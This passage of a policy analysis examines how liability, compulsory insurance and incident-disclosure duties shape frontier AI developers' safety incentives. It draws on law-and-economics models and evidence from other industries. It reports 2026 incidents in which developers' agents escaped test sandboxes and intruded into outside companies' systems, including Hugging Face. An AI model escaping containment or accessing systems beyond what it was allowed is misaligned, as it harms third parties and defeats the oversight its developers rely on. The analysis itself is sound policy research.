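Weil's proposals for heavier damages assume that a developer weighs the cost of a precaution against the damages it expects to pay without that precaution. The standard model of that choice comes from Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with direct regulation of safety. It does not model a duty to disclose, but its equations make it fairly easy to see what such a duty could change.

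### The model

A developer spends x on precautions in a year. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm H. The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

The best outcome for society is the lowest possible value of this total, which occurs when one more dollar spent on precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

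A developer that must pay for harm even if it was careful minimises a different total:

x + p(x) · q · min(H, A)

Here q is the chance that the developer has to pay after causing harm, A is the most it can pay, and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. If q is 1 and A is at least H, the two totals are identical, and the developer takes the precautions that are best for society. Otherwise it acts as if the harm were smaller than it is. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the working paper behind the article, shows that care stops rising once the possible harm exceeds the party's assets. A developer with $1 billion therefore takes the same precautions against a $50 billion harm as against a $5 billion one.

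Suppose, to invent an example, that a developer could spend $20 million a year on better isolation for its tests. The spending would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so society would gain $50 million for $20 million. The developer's own saving depends on q and A:

| Situation | q | A | Developer's yearly saving | Does it spend the $20 million? |
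|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | 1 | $5 billion or more | $50 million | Yes |
| Seldom has to pay | 0.2 | $5 billion or more | $10 million | No |
| Always liable, but with limited assets | 1 | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| Disclosure raises q | 0.6 | $5 billion or more | $30 million | Yes |
| Disclosure raises q, but assets are limited | 0.6 | $1 billion | $6 million | No |

A developer that can pay damages in full buys the precaution once q exceeds 0.4. A developer that is certain to be liable buys it once its assets exceed $2 billion.

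A victim gets paid only after finding out whose agent caused the damage, deciding to sue, and winning. Suppose victims who can identify the developer get paid 80% of the time. If disclosure raises the share who can identify it from a quarter to three-quarters, q, the probability that a victim is paid, rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

That works only if the information reaches the victim. A confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's DIGIT barely changes q, because neither office has to tell the injured company. A public notice or a duty to warn victims would raise it more. A developer that expects its report to help victims sue also has a reason not to file it. State fines hardly affect the calculation. If a developer won't spend $20 million to save $10 million in expected liability, the prospect of also avoiding a $1 million fine won't change its decision.

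The model also assumes that the developer knows p(x), but no frontier developer knows it with any precision. Shavell relaxes this assumption in his working paper and finds that parties who underestimate a danger take even less care. If the developer in the example wrongly believed that the precaution would cut the yearly chance of harm from 0.4% to 0.2%, it would expect to save only $10 million even with full liability. Reports of other developers' accidents could correct that belief, and the developer might then pay for the precaution without any change in compensation law.

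### When the developer cannot pay

In the table, disclosure does not lead the developer with $1 billion to take the precaution. Even if every victim identified the developer and won, the precaution would save it only $10 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay a judgment against it in full.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful party is not liable under negligence. Suppose a court would treat the $20 million precaution as the standard of care. A developer with $1 billion expects to pay $20 million a year in damages if it skips the precaution (2% of $1 billion) and nothing if it takes the precaution. It therefore breaks even by taking the precaution, whereas under strict liability it would lose $10 million. The developer with ample assets and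 a q of 0.2 also breaks even.

This advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions a careful developer would have taken, and that standard is still unsettled in frontier AI. Having to prove carelessness may also reduce q, especially when the evidence is in the developer's logs.

Negligence also does little to stop a developer from running too many risky tests. After the precaution, a 1% chance of a $5 billion harm remains, an expected cost of $50 million a year. Suppose the testing programme earns $40 million a year before precautions. Under negligence, a careful developer keeps $20 million of that and goes ahead, although society as a whole loses $30 million. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay in full would face costs of $70 million and cancel the programme. But a developer with few assets might continue under either rule. Shavell (2005) concluded more generally that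 parties unable to pay for the harm they might do take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care in them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this work to frontier AI. It also describes a partial offset. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so limited assets make precautions slightly cheaper for the company. For the developer with $1 billion, the offset is worth 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year, which would not change its decision.

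Compulsory insurance could change that. If q is 1, an insurer covering the full $5 billion would need to charge about $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it, leaving aside its own costs and profit. The developer would save $50 million in premiums by spending $20 million, even though it could not have paid the claim itself. The insurance would probably have to be compulsory, because four-fifths of the premium would cover losses that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims.

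The insurer must also be able to see the precaution. Shavell's 1986 article uses the example of a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well the operators are trained. If the premium is the same either way, the company saves nothing on it by training them well. An AI insurer could check whether a test environment has an open internet connection, but checking whether on-call staff take alerts seriously would be much harder.

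Limited assets are a more obvious problem for small companies than for the largest developers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among start-ups that sell AI legal services, which have little money and often limit their liability in their terms of service. Such terms reduce q for customers who accepted them, but would not ordinarily bind a stranger whose servers an agent had damaged.

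### How disclosure works without a lawsuit

An accident can cost a developer money in ways other than liability. In the invented example, the precaution cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it pays for itself if the accident would cost the developer $2 billion in any form. For a company worth $200 billion, that is 1% of its value. Disclosure can cause a loss that large even if nobody sues, if it drives away enough customers or investors.

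#### Customers and investors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to other businesses. Those businesses bear some of the costs when the model behaves unsafely, so they will pay more for a safer one. The provider invests in safety to charge that higher price. Competition among the businesses generally increases the investment. Audits and fines increase it too, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise safety and profits, but the state pays for them.

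Customers can pay for safety only if they can tell which models are safer, and disclosure could give them that information. But they have much less reason to pay for the protection of strangers. The Institute for Law & AI explains that users who are harmed can switch to a competitor, whereas third parties have no market leverage over the developer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face had no subscription to those agents that it could cancel. Since the 2026 incidents mostly harmed outsiders, customer demand looks like a weak incentive for developers to prevent the events that disclosure laws are meant to cover.

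Regulating a supply chain too lightly also carries some risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that choose how much to invest in performance and in safety, and examines how weak safety rules can backfire. A disclosure duty with small fines is a different kind of rule, but a weak requirement of any kind won't necessarily make models safer.

A public incident report may make it harder for a developer to raise money if it leads investors to expect lawsuits or lost sales. If they expect neither, they have little financial reason to object, even when the harm to others was large. A confidential report doesn't have this effect because investors don't see it.

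#### Insurers and staff

Insurers need accident data to set premiums, and disclosure can provide it. They will still charge little for a danger that is unlikely to produce a claim, so premiums work best as an incentive alongside liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds evidence from cyber insurance that fear of lawsuits can lead companies to call lawyers before safety engineers and conceal what investigators find. It recommends disclosure mandates and a government-run database that accepts anonymised reports and sends back analysis of trends.

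Having to describe a risk to outsiders can help employees who want to reduce it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that transparency about internal use can improve safety practices and assure board members and safety teams that the company takes the danger seriously. A safety engineer might also get a repair approved by pointing out that a quarterly summary is due soon. This won't work if lawyers write the summary without consulting the engineers, or if the engineers never see what the company sent.

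#### Regulators

In Shavell's model, a regulator sets one standard of care for everybody because it cannot tell how dangerous each party is. In his working paper's numerical example, parties could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. Parties that could cause less than $55,000 of harm then spend too much, and more dangerous parties spend too little.

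Liability did better than this standard when parties had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they had $60,000 and a 50% chance. With the richer parties, combining the two worked best, and the regulator could lower its standard to $70 because liability led the more dangerous parties to do more than the minimum.

Disclosure could give a regulator some of the information it lacks in this model. If reports showed that one developer's agents escaped far more often than another's, officials could require that developer to isolate its agents more strictly without burdening the rest. But they would need the expertise to read the reports and the power to act on them. SB 53 does not let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to stop a test.

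#### Other developers

A developer that learns how a rival's agents escaped can fix the same flaw before it causes another accident. Anthropic's review of its logs, which it began after OpenAI's disclosure, shows how quickly this can work. Liability doesn't reward the developer whose agents escaped for helping its rivals avoid accidents, so a legal duty to share what it learned can prevent accidents that liability alone would not.

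Confidentiality blocks this channel unless officials pass the lesson on. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that publishing details of safeguards could reveal proprietary methods to competitors and help attackers or misaligned models get around those safeguards.

#### When readers cannot judge what they read

Critics call disclosure "transparency washing" when it produces no substantive improvement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues in response that public disclosure makes accountability more likely, because journalists, researchers and civil society can work with the information alongside the government. This argument does not apply to reports that only an agency sees.

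Public documents can also be hard to compare. If one developer reports that its agents escaped in three tests and another reports none, the second may have safer agents or may have run easier tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work within a developer, suggests that a standard rating system could help where the assessments are similar enough. It also says that developers may be more willing to admit evaluators if the findings stay private, but that they then face no public pressure to fix serious problems. One compromise would let a developer block publication of the findings but require it to publish the purpose and dates of the assessment.

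### Can a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A developer can disclose only what it knows. Polinsky and Shavell (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2012) found that a duty to disclose can make companies less willing to learn about the dangers of their products.

In the model, each company sells a different product and at first knows only the range of harm the product might cause. It can pay for a test that reveals the expected harm and can prove the result to customers. Customers bear the harm, so they buy less when they expect more of it. They cannot tell whether a company that discloses no result got a bad one or never ran the test.

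If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silence, but they can't assume it hides a bad result, because some silent companies did not test. Under a mandatory rule, a company must publish whatever it finds, so customers can take silence to mean that it ran no test.

In an invented example that fits the model, a product is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, and under the voluntary rule testing is cheap enough for two-thirds of companies to do it.

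| Company's position | Profit if disclosure is voluntary | Profit if disclosure is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds low risk | $100 million | $100 million |
| Tests and finds high risk | $49 million, by staying silent | $36 million |
| Does not test | $49 million | $64 million |
| Average profit from testing, before its cost | $74.5 million | $68 million |
| Value of testing to the company | $25.5 million | $4 million |

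A company whose test costs $6 million would run it under the voluntary rule but not under the mandatory one. Under the mandatory rule, a bad result costs the company more, and not testing hurts it less because customers no longer suspect an untested company of hiding a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Customers learn about high-risk products only under the mandatory rule, and more testing can be wasteful. In this example, a test would be worth $8 million to society if customers always learned the result, yet under the voluntary rule a company would pay up to $25.5 million for a test.

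Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had reached the starker result that a seller will decline to test, and so have nothing to disclose, only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model, so under a voluntary rule buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result. This pushes sellers to test and publish. Under a mandatory rule, buyers can believe that a silent seller has not tested. Testing a frontier model is expensive, so Polinsky and Shavell's version fits AI better on this point.

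#### What liability does to the result

Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care does not pay for the remaining harm, so its customers still bear it and still want to know how large it is.

Under strict liability, customers know that the company will compensate them in full, so the size of the risk no longer affects their decision to buy. Voluntary and mandatory disclosure then have the same effect on testing. The company still wants to know the risk so that it can set a price that covers its expected payments. The EU's new product liability rules for software, also noted in *Three Ceilings* (2026), move part of the European consumer market closer to this case. The result would weaken if the company could not pay in full or if customers doubted that they could win a claim.

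#### How well the model fits frontier AI

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the product's customers suffer the harm. When an agent attacks a stranger, customers may not much care what the developer's tests showed. The developer then gains little by hiding a bad result or publishing a good one. A duty to disclose therefore no longer discourages testing by threatening sales, but the market gives the developer little reason to test.

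The model also leaves out repair, since a company sets its level of care before it learns the test result. AI developers often test a system so they can fix it. A developer that would have to pay for an accident wants to find any flaws before one happens, whether or not it must disclose them. Limited assets or a low q would weaken that motive.

Shavell found that mandatory disclosure produces the ideal amount of investigation when buyers and sellers start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, later found that it does not when sellers know more than buyers before investigating an asset. Developers are in a similar position, because they usually suspect something about a model before they run a formal test. A developer with a private suspicion might avoid the test that would confirm it, because the result would have to be reported.

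Reporting duties also tempt companies to monitor less, because a company that never reads its test logs may find nothing it has to report. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by searching old logs, and a broader reporting duty would add legal work to every such discovery.

Negligence law offers some protection against deliberate ignorance. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer that ignores discoverable signs of danger it already has is in an even weaker position than the tugboat owners, who had failed to get the equipment that would have warned them. A developer therefore cannot assume that not testing will protect it in court, but if it does test, failing to act on the results could also count against it.

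### Do required risk assessments solve the problem?

If the state could require exactly the right tests, a duty to disclose the results could not discourage a developer from running them. Polinsky and Shavell accept this, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic its smoke is.

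An AI rule could easily have similar gaps. A regulator might require developers to test whether an agent can leave its sandbox, but overlook that several agents might cooperate through a package service. It could add a test for such cooperation after the Hugging Face intrusion, but by then developers would be working with different models and tools.

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests mostly to the developer's own framework. This reduces the chance that officials will require an obsolete test, but it lets the developer choose one that it expects to pass. *Test Design*, an economic model of certification, finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Raising the standard for a pass can make such tests more informative. Similarly, readers would learn little from a statement that an AI model passed its containment test unless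 they knew how hard the test was.

Required assessments therefore solve only part of the problem. They work best for dangers that officials can already describe, such as an open internet connection or access to model weights. For less familiar dangers, a developer would find it harder to prepare for an outside evaluator who could choose some of the tests. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, which is useful but does not let them choose tests.

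All these measures cost money even in years without an accident. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists administrative cost among four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation, along with who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, and whether it will be sued. Liability costs less to administer because courts become involved only after harm. For harms as large as those in the state laws, that saving is small compared with the damage from acting too late.

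| Rule | What it rewards | When it acts | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident reporting | Telling officials promptly | After the developer discovers a qualifying event | Undetected events; lessons that officials do not pass on | Staff time; less reason to look for incidents |
| Public disclosure of risks and incidents | A good safety record that outsiders can see | At release and after incidents | Harm to strangers that customers ignore; results that readers cannot interpret | Possible leaks to rivals and attackers; sometimes less testing |
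| Required risk assessments | Running the specified tests | Before release or during internal use | Dangers outside the tests | Testing every covered model, including safe ones |
| Negligence | Meeting the court's standard of care | After harm, though the prospect of paying acts earlier | Near misses; carelessness that victims cannot prove; harm that remains despite care | Disputes over what a careful developer would have done |
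| Strict liability | Any precaution, or reduction in risky activity, that lowers expected payments | After harm, though the prospect of paying acts earlier | Near misses; untraced harm; losses beyond the developer's assets | Disputes over cause and damages |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Precautions that the insurer can observe | Before harm, through the premium | Precautions that the insurer cannot observe; uninsurable losses | Premiums and inspections |

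## What other industries show about disclosure and liability

Shavell's models predict the direction of a rule's effect on a company, but not its size. Researchers have measured the size in industries where a rule applied to some companies before others, or never applied to some.

### Naming employers that break safety rules

The strongest evidence that publicity changes behaviour comes from American workplaces. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces for hazards. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Local newspapers and trade publications often reported the penalties.

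A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the first was far more likely to appear in the newspaper because inspection offices were supposed to issue press releases for fines above a cutoff between those amounts. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres. Across the 9,761 inspections over the following three years in Johnson's online appendix, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near employers whose fines were just above the cutoff. The offices did not follow their rule closely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per visit for each press release, a fall of 73% from the average of 2.3.

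*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) cites other research finding that a typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. A newspaper story about a neighbouring workplace therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection did. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

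However, the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies that the true effect could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The figure of 210 also depends a good deal on the counting method. Johnson's 2017 draft, which ignored workplaces more than five kilometres away, put it at "at least 40". The same draft found fewer inspections prompted by deaths or serious accidents, which suggests that employers were removing real hazards as well as preparing for inspections.

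Where unions were strong, each press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations among workplaces in the same sector within ten kilometres. Employers did not react where unions were weak or in other sectors. Johnson argues that a press release gives workers something to bargain with, which is useful only if they already have bargaining power. Johnson (2022) also reports larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers.

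### Putting old information where investors will see it

OSHA's press releases contained new information, whereas the mine-safety rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed researchers to test whether it helps to repeat information that is already public. The Act required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the federal mine-safety agency had published inspection results for each mine on its website since 2000. These owners also had to announce any order about an imminent danger within four business days.

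*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines relative to the others. But coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

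Share prices fell by 0.41% on average when a company announced an imminent-danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. The funds that sold most had promised their customers socially responsible investing. The government usually posted the same orders on its website within a day, but apparently few investors looked there.

The study's main weakness is that Congress passed the law after a disaster, the April 2010 explosion that killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Public anger might have pushed large listed companies to improve safety even without new disclosure. The researchers found that the two groups of mines had not responded differently to an earlier safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. This makes public anger a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Upper Big Branch was a bigger disaster.

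### Warning people after a data breach

Data-breach laws are closer to AI incident reporting, because the company itself must disclose an event that outsiders may not know about. But the evidence that these laws work is much weaker.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used data from 2002 to 2009 to compare identity theft in US states before and after they adopted such laws with identity theft in states that had not yet adopted one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier manuscript by Romanosky and colleagues, based on 800 half-yearly observations from the 50 states, gave an estimate of 5.7%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%.

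The study's data are complaints that victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission, and many victims never complain. A law that makes people more alert to identity theft might also lead more of them to report it, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The complaints also cover every kind of identity theft, from stolen wallets to hacked databases, which makes it hard to isolate the thefts that a breach notice could have prevented. Surveys cited in the study traced only 12% to 35% of cases to companies.

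State laws also vary, and *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effect of individual provisions. The study used complaints since 2000 to compare each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of states that had not.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Duty also covers breaches of encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
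| Company must notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
| People affected may sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Company must give notice even if it thinks the risk is low | About 5% more |

The first row is the best evidence that reporting to a government office can do some good, which is encouraging for laws like SB 53. Kesari attributes the benefit to regulators investigating breaches and recovering money for consumers. California's Office of Emergency Services can do neither under SB 53, but it can pass a report to the Attorney General, who can do both.

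The last row could be an argument against making developers report near misses. But the extra complaints may come partly from people who checked their accounts after receiving a notice and reported something they would otherwise have missed. People can also grow tired of warnings and ignore the ones that matter, but a state office should be able to sort reports better than a consumer who receives many notices.

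By contrast, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no benefit from the laws that all 50 states and the District of Columbia passed between 2003 and 2018. The number and size of breaches showed no fall, and misuse of the data showed no later fall. They suggest that the laws were too inconsistent and that too little information reached the public.

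However, Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out that when a law forces companies to disclose breaches, more breaches enter the statistics, so a real improvement in security could look like no change. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) adds that organisations with weak security may not detect a breach. Both problems would affect any count of AI incidents. After a new reporting law, a rising total might mean that agents were escaping more often or that developers had started looking for escapes.

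*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) concludes that the effectiveness of breach laws is "far from settled", even after two decades and 50 state laws. This suggests that the three state AI laws will be hard to evaluate quickly.

### Can a company's own figures be trusted?

Congress created the US Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. It requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, so supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory as a success.

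Romanosky and colleagues cite James Hamilton's finding that the first publication reduced share prices by an average of 0.3%, or $4.1 million per company, in a day. They also cite Konar and Cohen, who found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions the most.

But the factories supplied those emissions figures themselves, often from estimates rather than measurements. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show falls as large as the factories claimed. The reported numbers for lead and nitric acid also lacked the pattern usually found in genuine measurements, where the first digit is more often a 1 than a 9. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch at one site proves little. But the pattern across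 many sites is a good reason to doubt some of the reported improvement.

The workplace and mine studies largely avoid this problem because government inspectors recorded the violations. No one regularly inspects AI companies for the American states, and Illinois's auditors will not start until 2028. Until then, a fall in reported incidents at an AI developer would rest on the company's own reporting, as a factory's emissions form does.

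### What happens when people cannot sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines the effect of liability by comparing patients in the US military health system who could sue for negligent care with those who could not. Active-duty service members could not sue over care at military hospitals, but their relatives treated at the same hospitals could. At civilian hospitals, both groups could sue. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, more patients had to use civilian ones, which made it possible to separate the effect of the legal rule from patients' own choices about where to go.

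Frakes and Gruber found that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to those patients' health. Liability led doctors to provide more tests and treatment, but without a measurable improvement in health. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive, and average outcomes might not reveal rare, serious mistakes, which matter most in a comparison with AI. Even so, the result suggests that a developer facing lawsuits could spend heavily on measures that look careful in court but do little for safety.

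Evidence from workplace deaths is more favourable to making companies pay. Almost every US state requires most employers to carry insurance that compensates injured workers whether or not the employer was at fault, and larger employers with bad safety records pay higher premiums. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) combined a national survey of workers from the early 1980s with official figures on deaths by state and industry. They compared places with lower benefits to places with higher benefits, where injuries cost insurers more. They estimated that death rates would have been at least a fifth higher without this insurance.

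That is a large effect, and it supports the case for compulsory insurance if insurers can tell how safe each company is. But every state had some version of this insurance, so the researchers had to extrapolate from differences in benefits to estimate what would happen without any. States with generous benefits might also have had safer workplaces for other reasons. An insurer can learn a steelmaker's safety record from hundreds of claims, but an AI developer might have no claims before its first disaster.

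#### Liability that reaches suppliers

How liability affects new technology depends partly on which companies in the supply chain bear it. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap polymer used in them. In response, DuPont and other large suppliers withdrew from the market for permanent implants, where their legal concerns were large relative to their sales.

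*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this episode. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change noticeably, so most of the lost innovation was at companies that used the material. Patent counts don't measure how much inventions benefit patients, and one episode in one industry may be unusual. Congress responded to the problem in 1998 with a statute protecting suppliers of implant materials.

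A frontier developer is in DuPont's position when it sells access to a general-purpose model. If hospital-software firms bring in a tiny share of its revenue but a large share of its legal risk, it might refuse to serve them. Liability would then reduce harm in that market partly by reducing the number of products. The comparison is much weaker for a developer testing its own agents, because the developer cannot avoid the risk by dropping a customer.

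### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In October 2023, the driverless-taxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete report. Averages across thousands of workplaces are of little use for judging what happens when one prominent company does this.

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator had required companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles within one day of learning of them and to update the report within ten days. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an automated Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

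Cruise reported the crash on time but left out the dragging, which it had a duty to report, and omitted it again in its ten-day update. In meetings with officials on 3 October, its staff tried to show a video of the whole event over a poor internet connection but did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings.

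On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

| Consequence | Approximate cost |
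|---|---|
| Civil penalty from the federal road-safety regulator | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine for a false report | $500,000 |
| Penalty from California's utilities regulator | $112,500 |
| Settlement with the pedestrian, according to press reports | $8–12 million |
| Restructuring costs recorded for late 2023 | $500 million |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million. The restructuring alone cost more than 200 times as much, not counting the fares, time and lead Cruise lost while its cars were off the road. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

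The sentence missing from Cruise's report was only partly responsible for what followed. Dragging an injured woman along a street would have damaged trust in Cruise somewhat, however honestly the company described it. General Motors also blamed the expense of the business and growing competition. Still, the omission widened the problem from one manoeuvre, which engineers could fix, to whether officials could believe anything Cruise told them.

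Companies have often lost much less trust after data breaches. Romanosky and colleagues cite the retailer TJ Maxx, which reported costs of $178 million after a breach of more than 47 million customer records. A year later, its quarterly profits had risen by 47%. They also cite studies which found that companies' shares fell by only 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered.

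The difference probably has a lot to do with permits. Cruise needed state permits to operate driverless taxis in California, and the state could take them away in a day. TJ Maxx needed no such permission to sell clothes, so it could lose some goodwill and carry on. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is similar to the penalties Cruise paid, but the law gives California no power to suspend an AI developer's operations, and the suspension hurt Cruise more than the penalties did.

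### How far the comparison with AI goes

Johnson found that publicity about one company changed the behaviour of neighbouring companies in the same sector, and this is perhaps the finding most likely to apply to AI developers. Frontier developers watch each other closely, and Anthropic searched its old test logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. This is only one example, but it is the reaction we would expect from Johnson's results.

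It depended on OpenAI making its account public. The results for workplaces and mines both come from information that outsiders could read, whereas incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are confidential. The 73% fall in violations is therefore evidence for public disclosure, which is a different policy from the reporting those laws require. Kesari's result on notifying regulators is more relevant, but it concerns offices with years of experience investigating breaches.

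Staff at AI companies might play the part that unions played in Johnson's study. Experienced researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, so their employer has reason to listen if they object to how it runs its tests. But factory workers were bargaining over their own safety, while AI staff would have to take risks for strangers, such as the Fresno bookkeepers in the earlier example. They can do so only if they learn what happened, and they won't learn it from a confidential report that stays with the legal department.

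Because large harms are rare, it is much harder to check whether an AI rule works. Mines produce enough injuries for researchers to detect a 13% fall. Suppose the industry-wide chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, and a new law reduced it by the same 13%. Over 20 years, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 0.2 to about 0.17. Nobody could detect that reduction in the record, even though it might be worth more than everything the mine law achieved.

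Researchers would have to count something more common than AI catastrophes, such as escapes from test environments. This is reasonable if escapes and catastrophes have the same causes. Christensen and colleagues could check a similar assumption for mines because they had figures for injuries as well as citations, but there is no equivalent check for AI catastrophes.

The small number of developers is another obstacle. Johnson could compare hundreds of groups of workplaces on either side of a cutoff, but there are perhaps a dozen large frontier developers. One company's bad year could change the industry's total, and all the developers face nearly the same state laws at the same time. Developers just below the $500 million revenue threshold would make a natural comparison, but there may be only one or two.

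AI failures are also difficult to reproduce. A workplace inspector can photograph a missing guardrail as proof, but an AI agent's behaviour may change with its instructions, its tools or the software around it, as OpenAI found with the models that attacked Hugging Face. An official comparing two developers' incident totals would therefore struggle to tell which deserved the bad publicity, and an insurer would have the same difficulty setting a premium.

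It is too early to study the AI laws themselves in this way. By 4 December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and California had not yet published its first annual summary of incident reports. The laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect. An outside researcher could compare the safety frameworks that developers published before and after SB 53 to see whether they had become more detailed. To learn whether the tests had become safer, the researcher would need a consistent count of escapes before and after the law, which would have to come from logs that developers may already have deleted.

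## Whether to report when a report can be used in court

Researchers can count escapes only if developers write them down, but a developer's lawyers may prefer to have no written record. A candid incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Other developers could use it to fix the same flaw, but Hoefer points out that claimants, regulators and prosecutors could also use it to prove how much the company knew and how early.

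On 2 December 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the House Oversight Committee that the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. A thorough incident report largely records such decisions, and a negligence claim depends on them.

A prosecutor would want the report even more. The CyberScoop article *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) says that the main federal hacking law requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, and that in many of the 2026 cases no human had asked the agent to break in. A report showing that managers knew an agent was inside another company's network and let it carry on could supply much of the missing proof of intent. A report showing that nobody knew may help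 the developer instead.

In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Jay Clayton, the head of the federal Super Intelligence Force, asked for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. In the same interview, he said that developers are responsible if their products hack websites.

### What reporting and silence cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's agent has damaged several companies' systems, and only the developer knows whose agent it was. A candid report would raise the damages it expects to pay by $40 million. If it conceals the incident, there is a 0.3 probability that the truth comes out anyway. It would then face the same $40 million, a $1 million fine for failing to report, and further losses X, such as lost customers and penalties for the cover-up. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of concealment is:

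0.3 × (40 + 1 + X)

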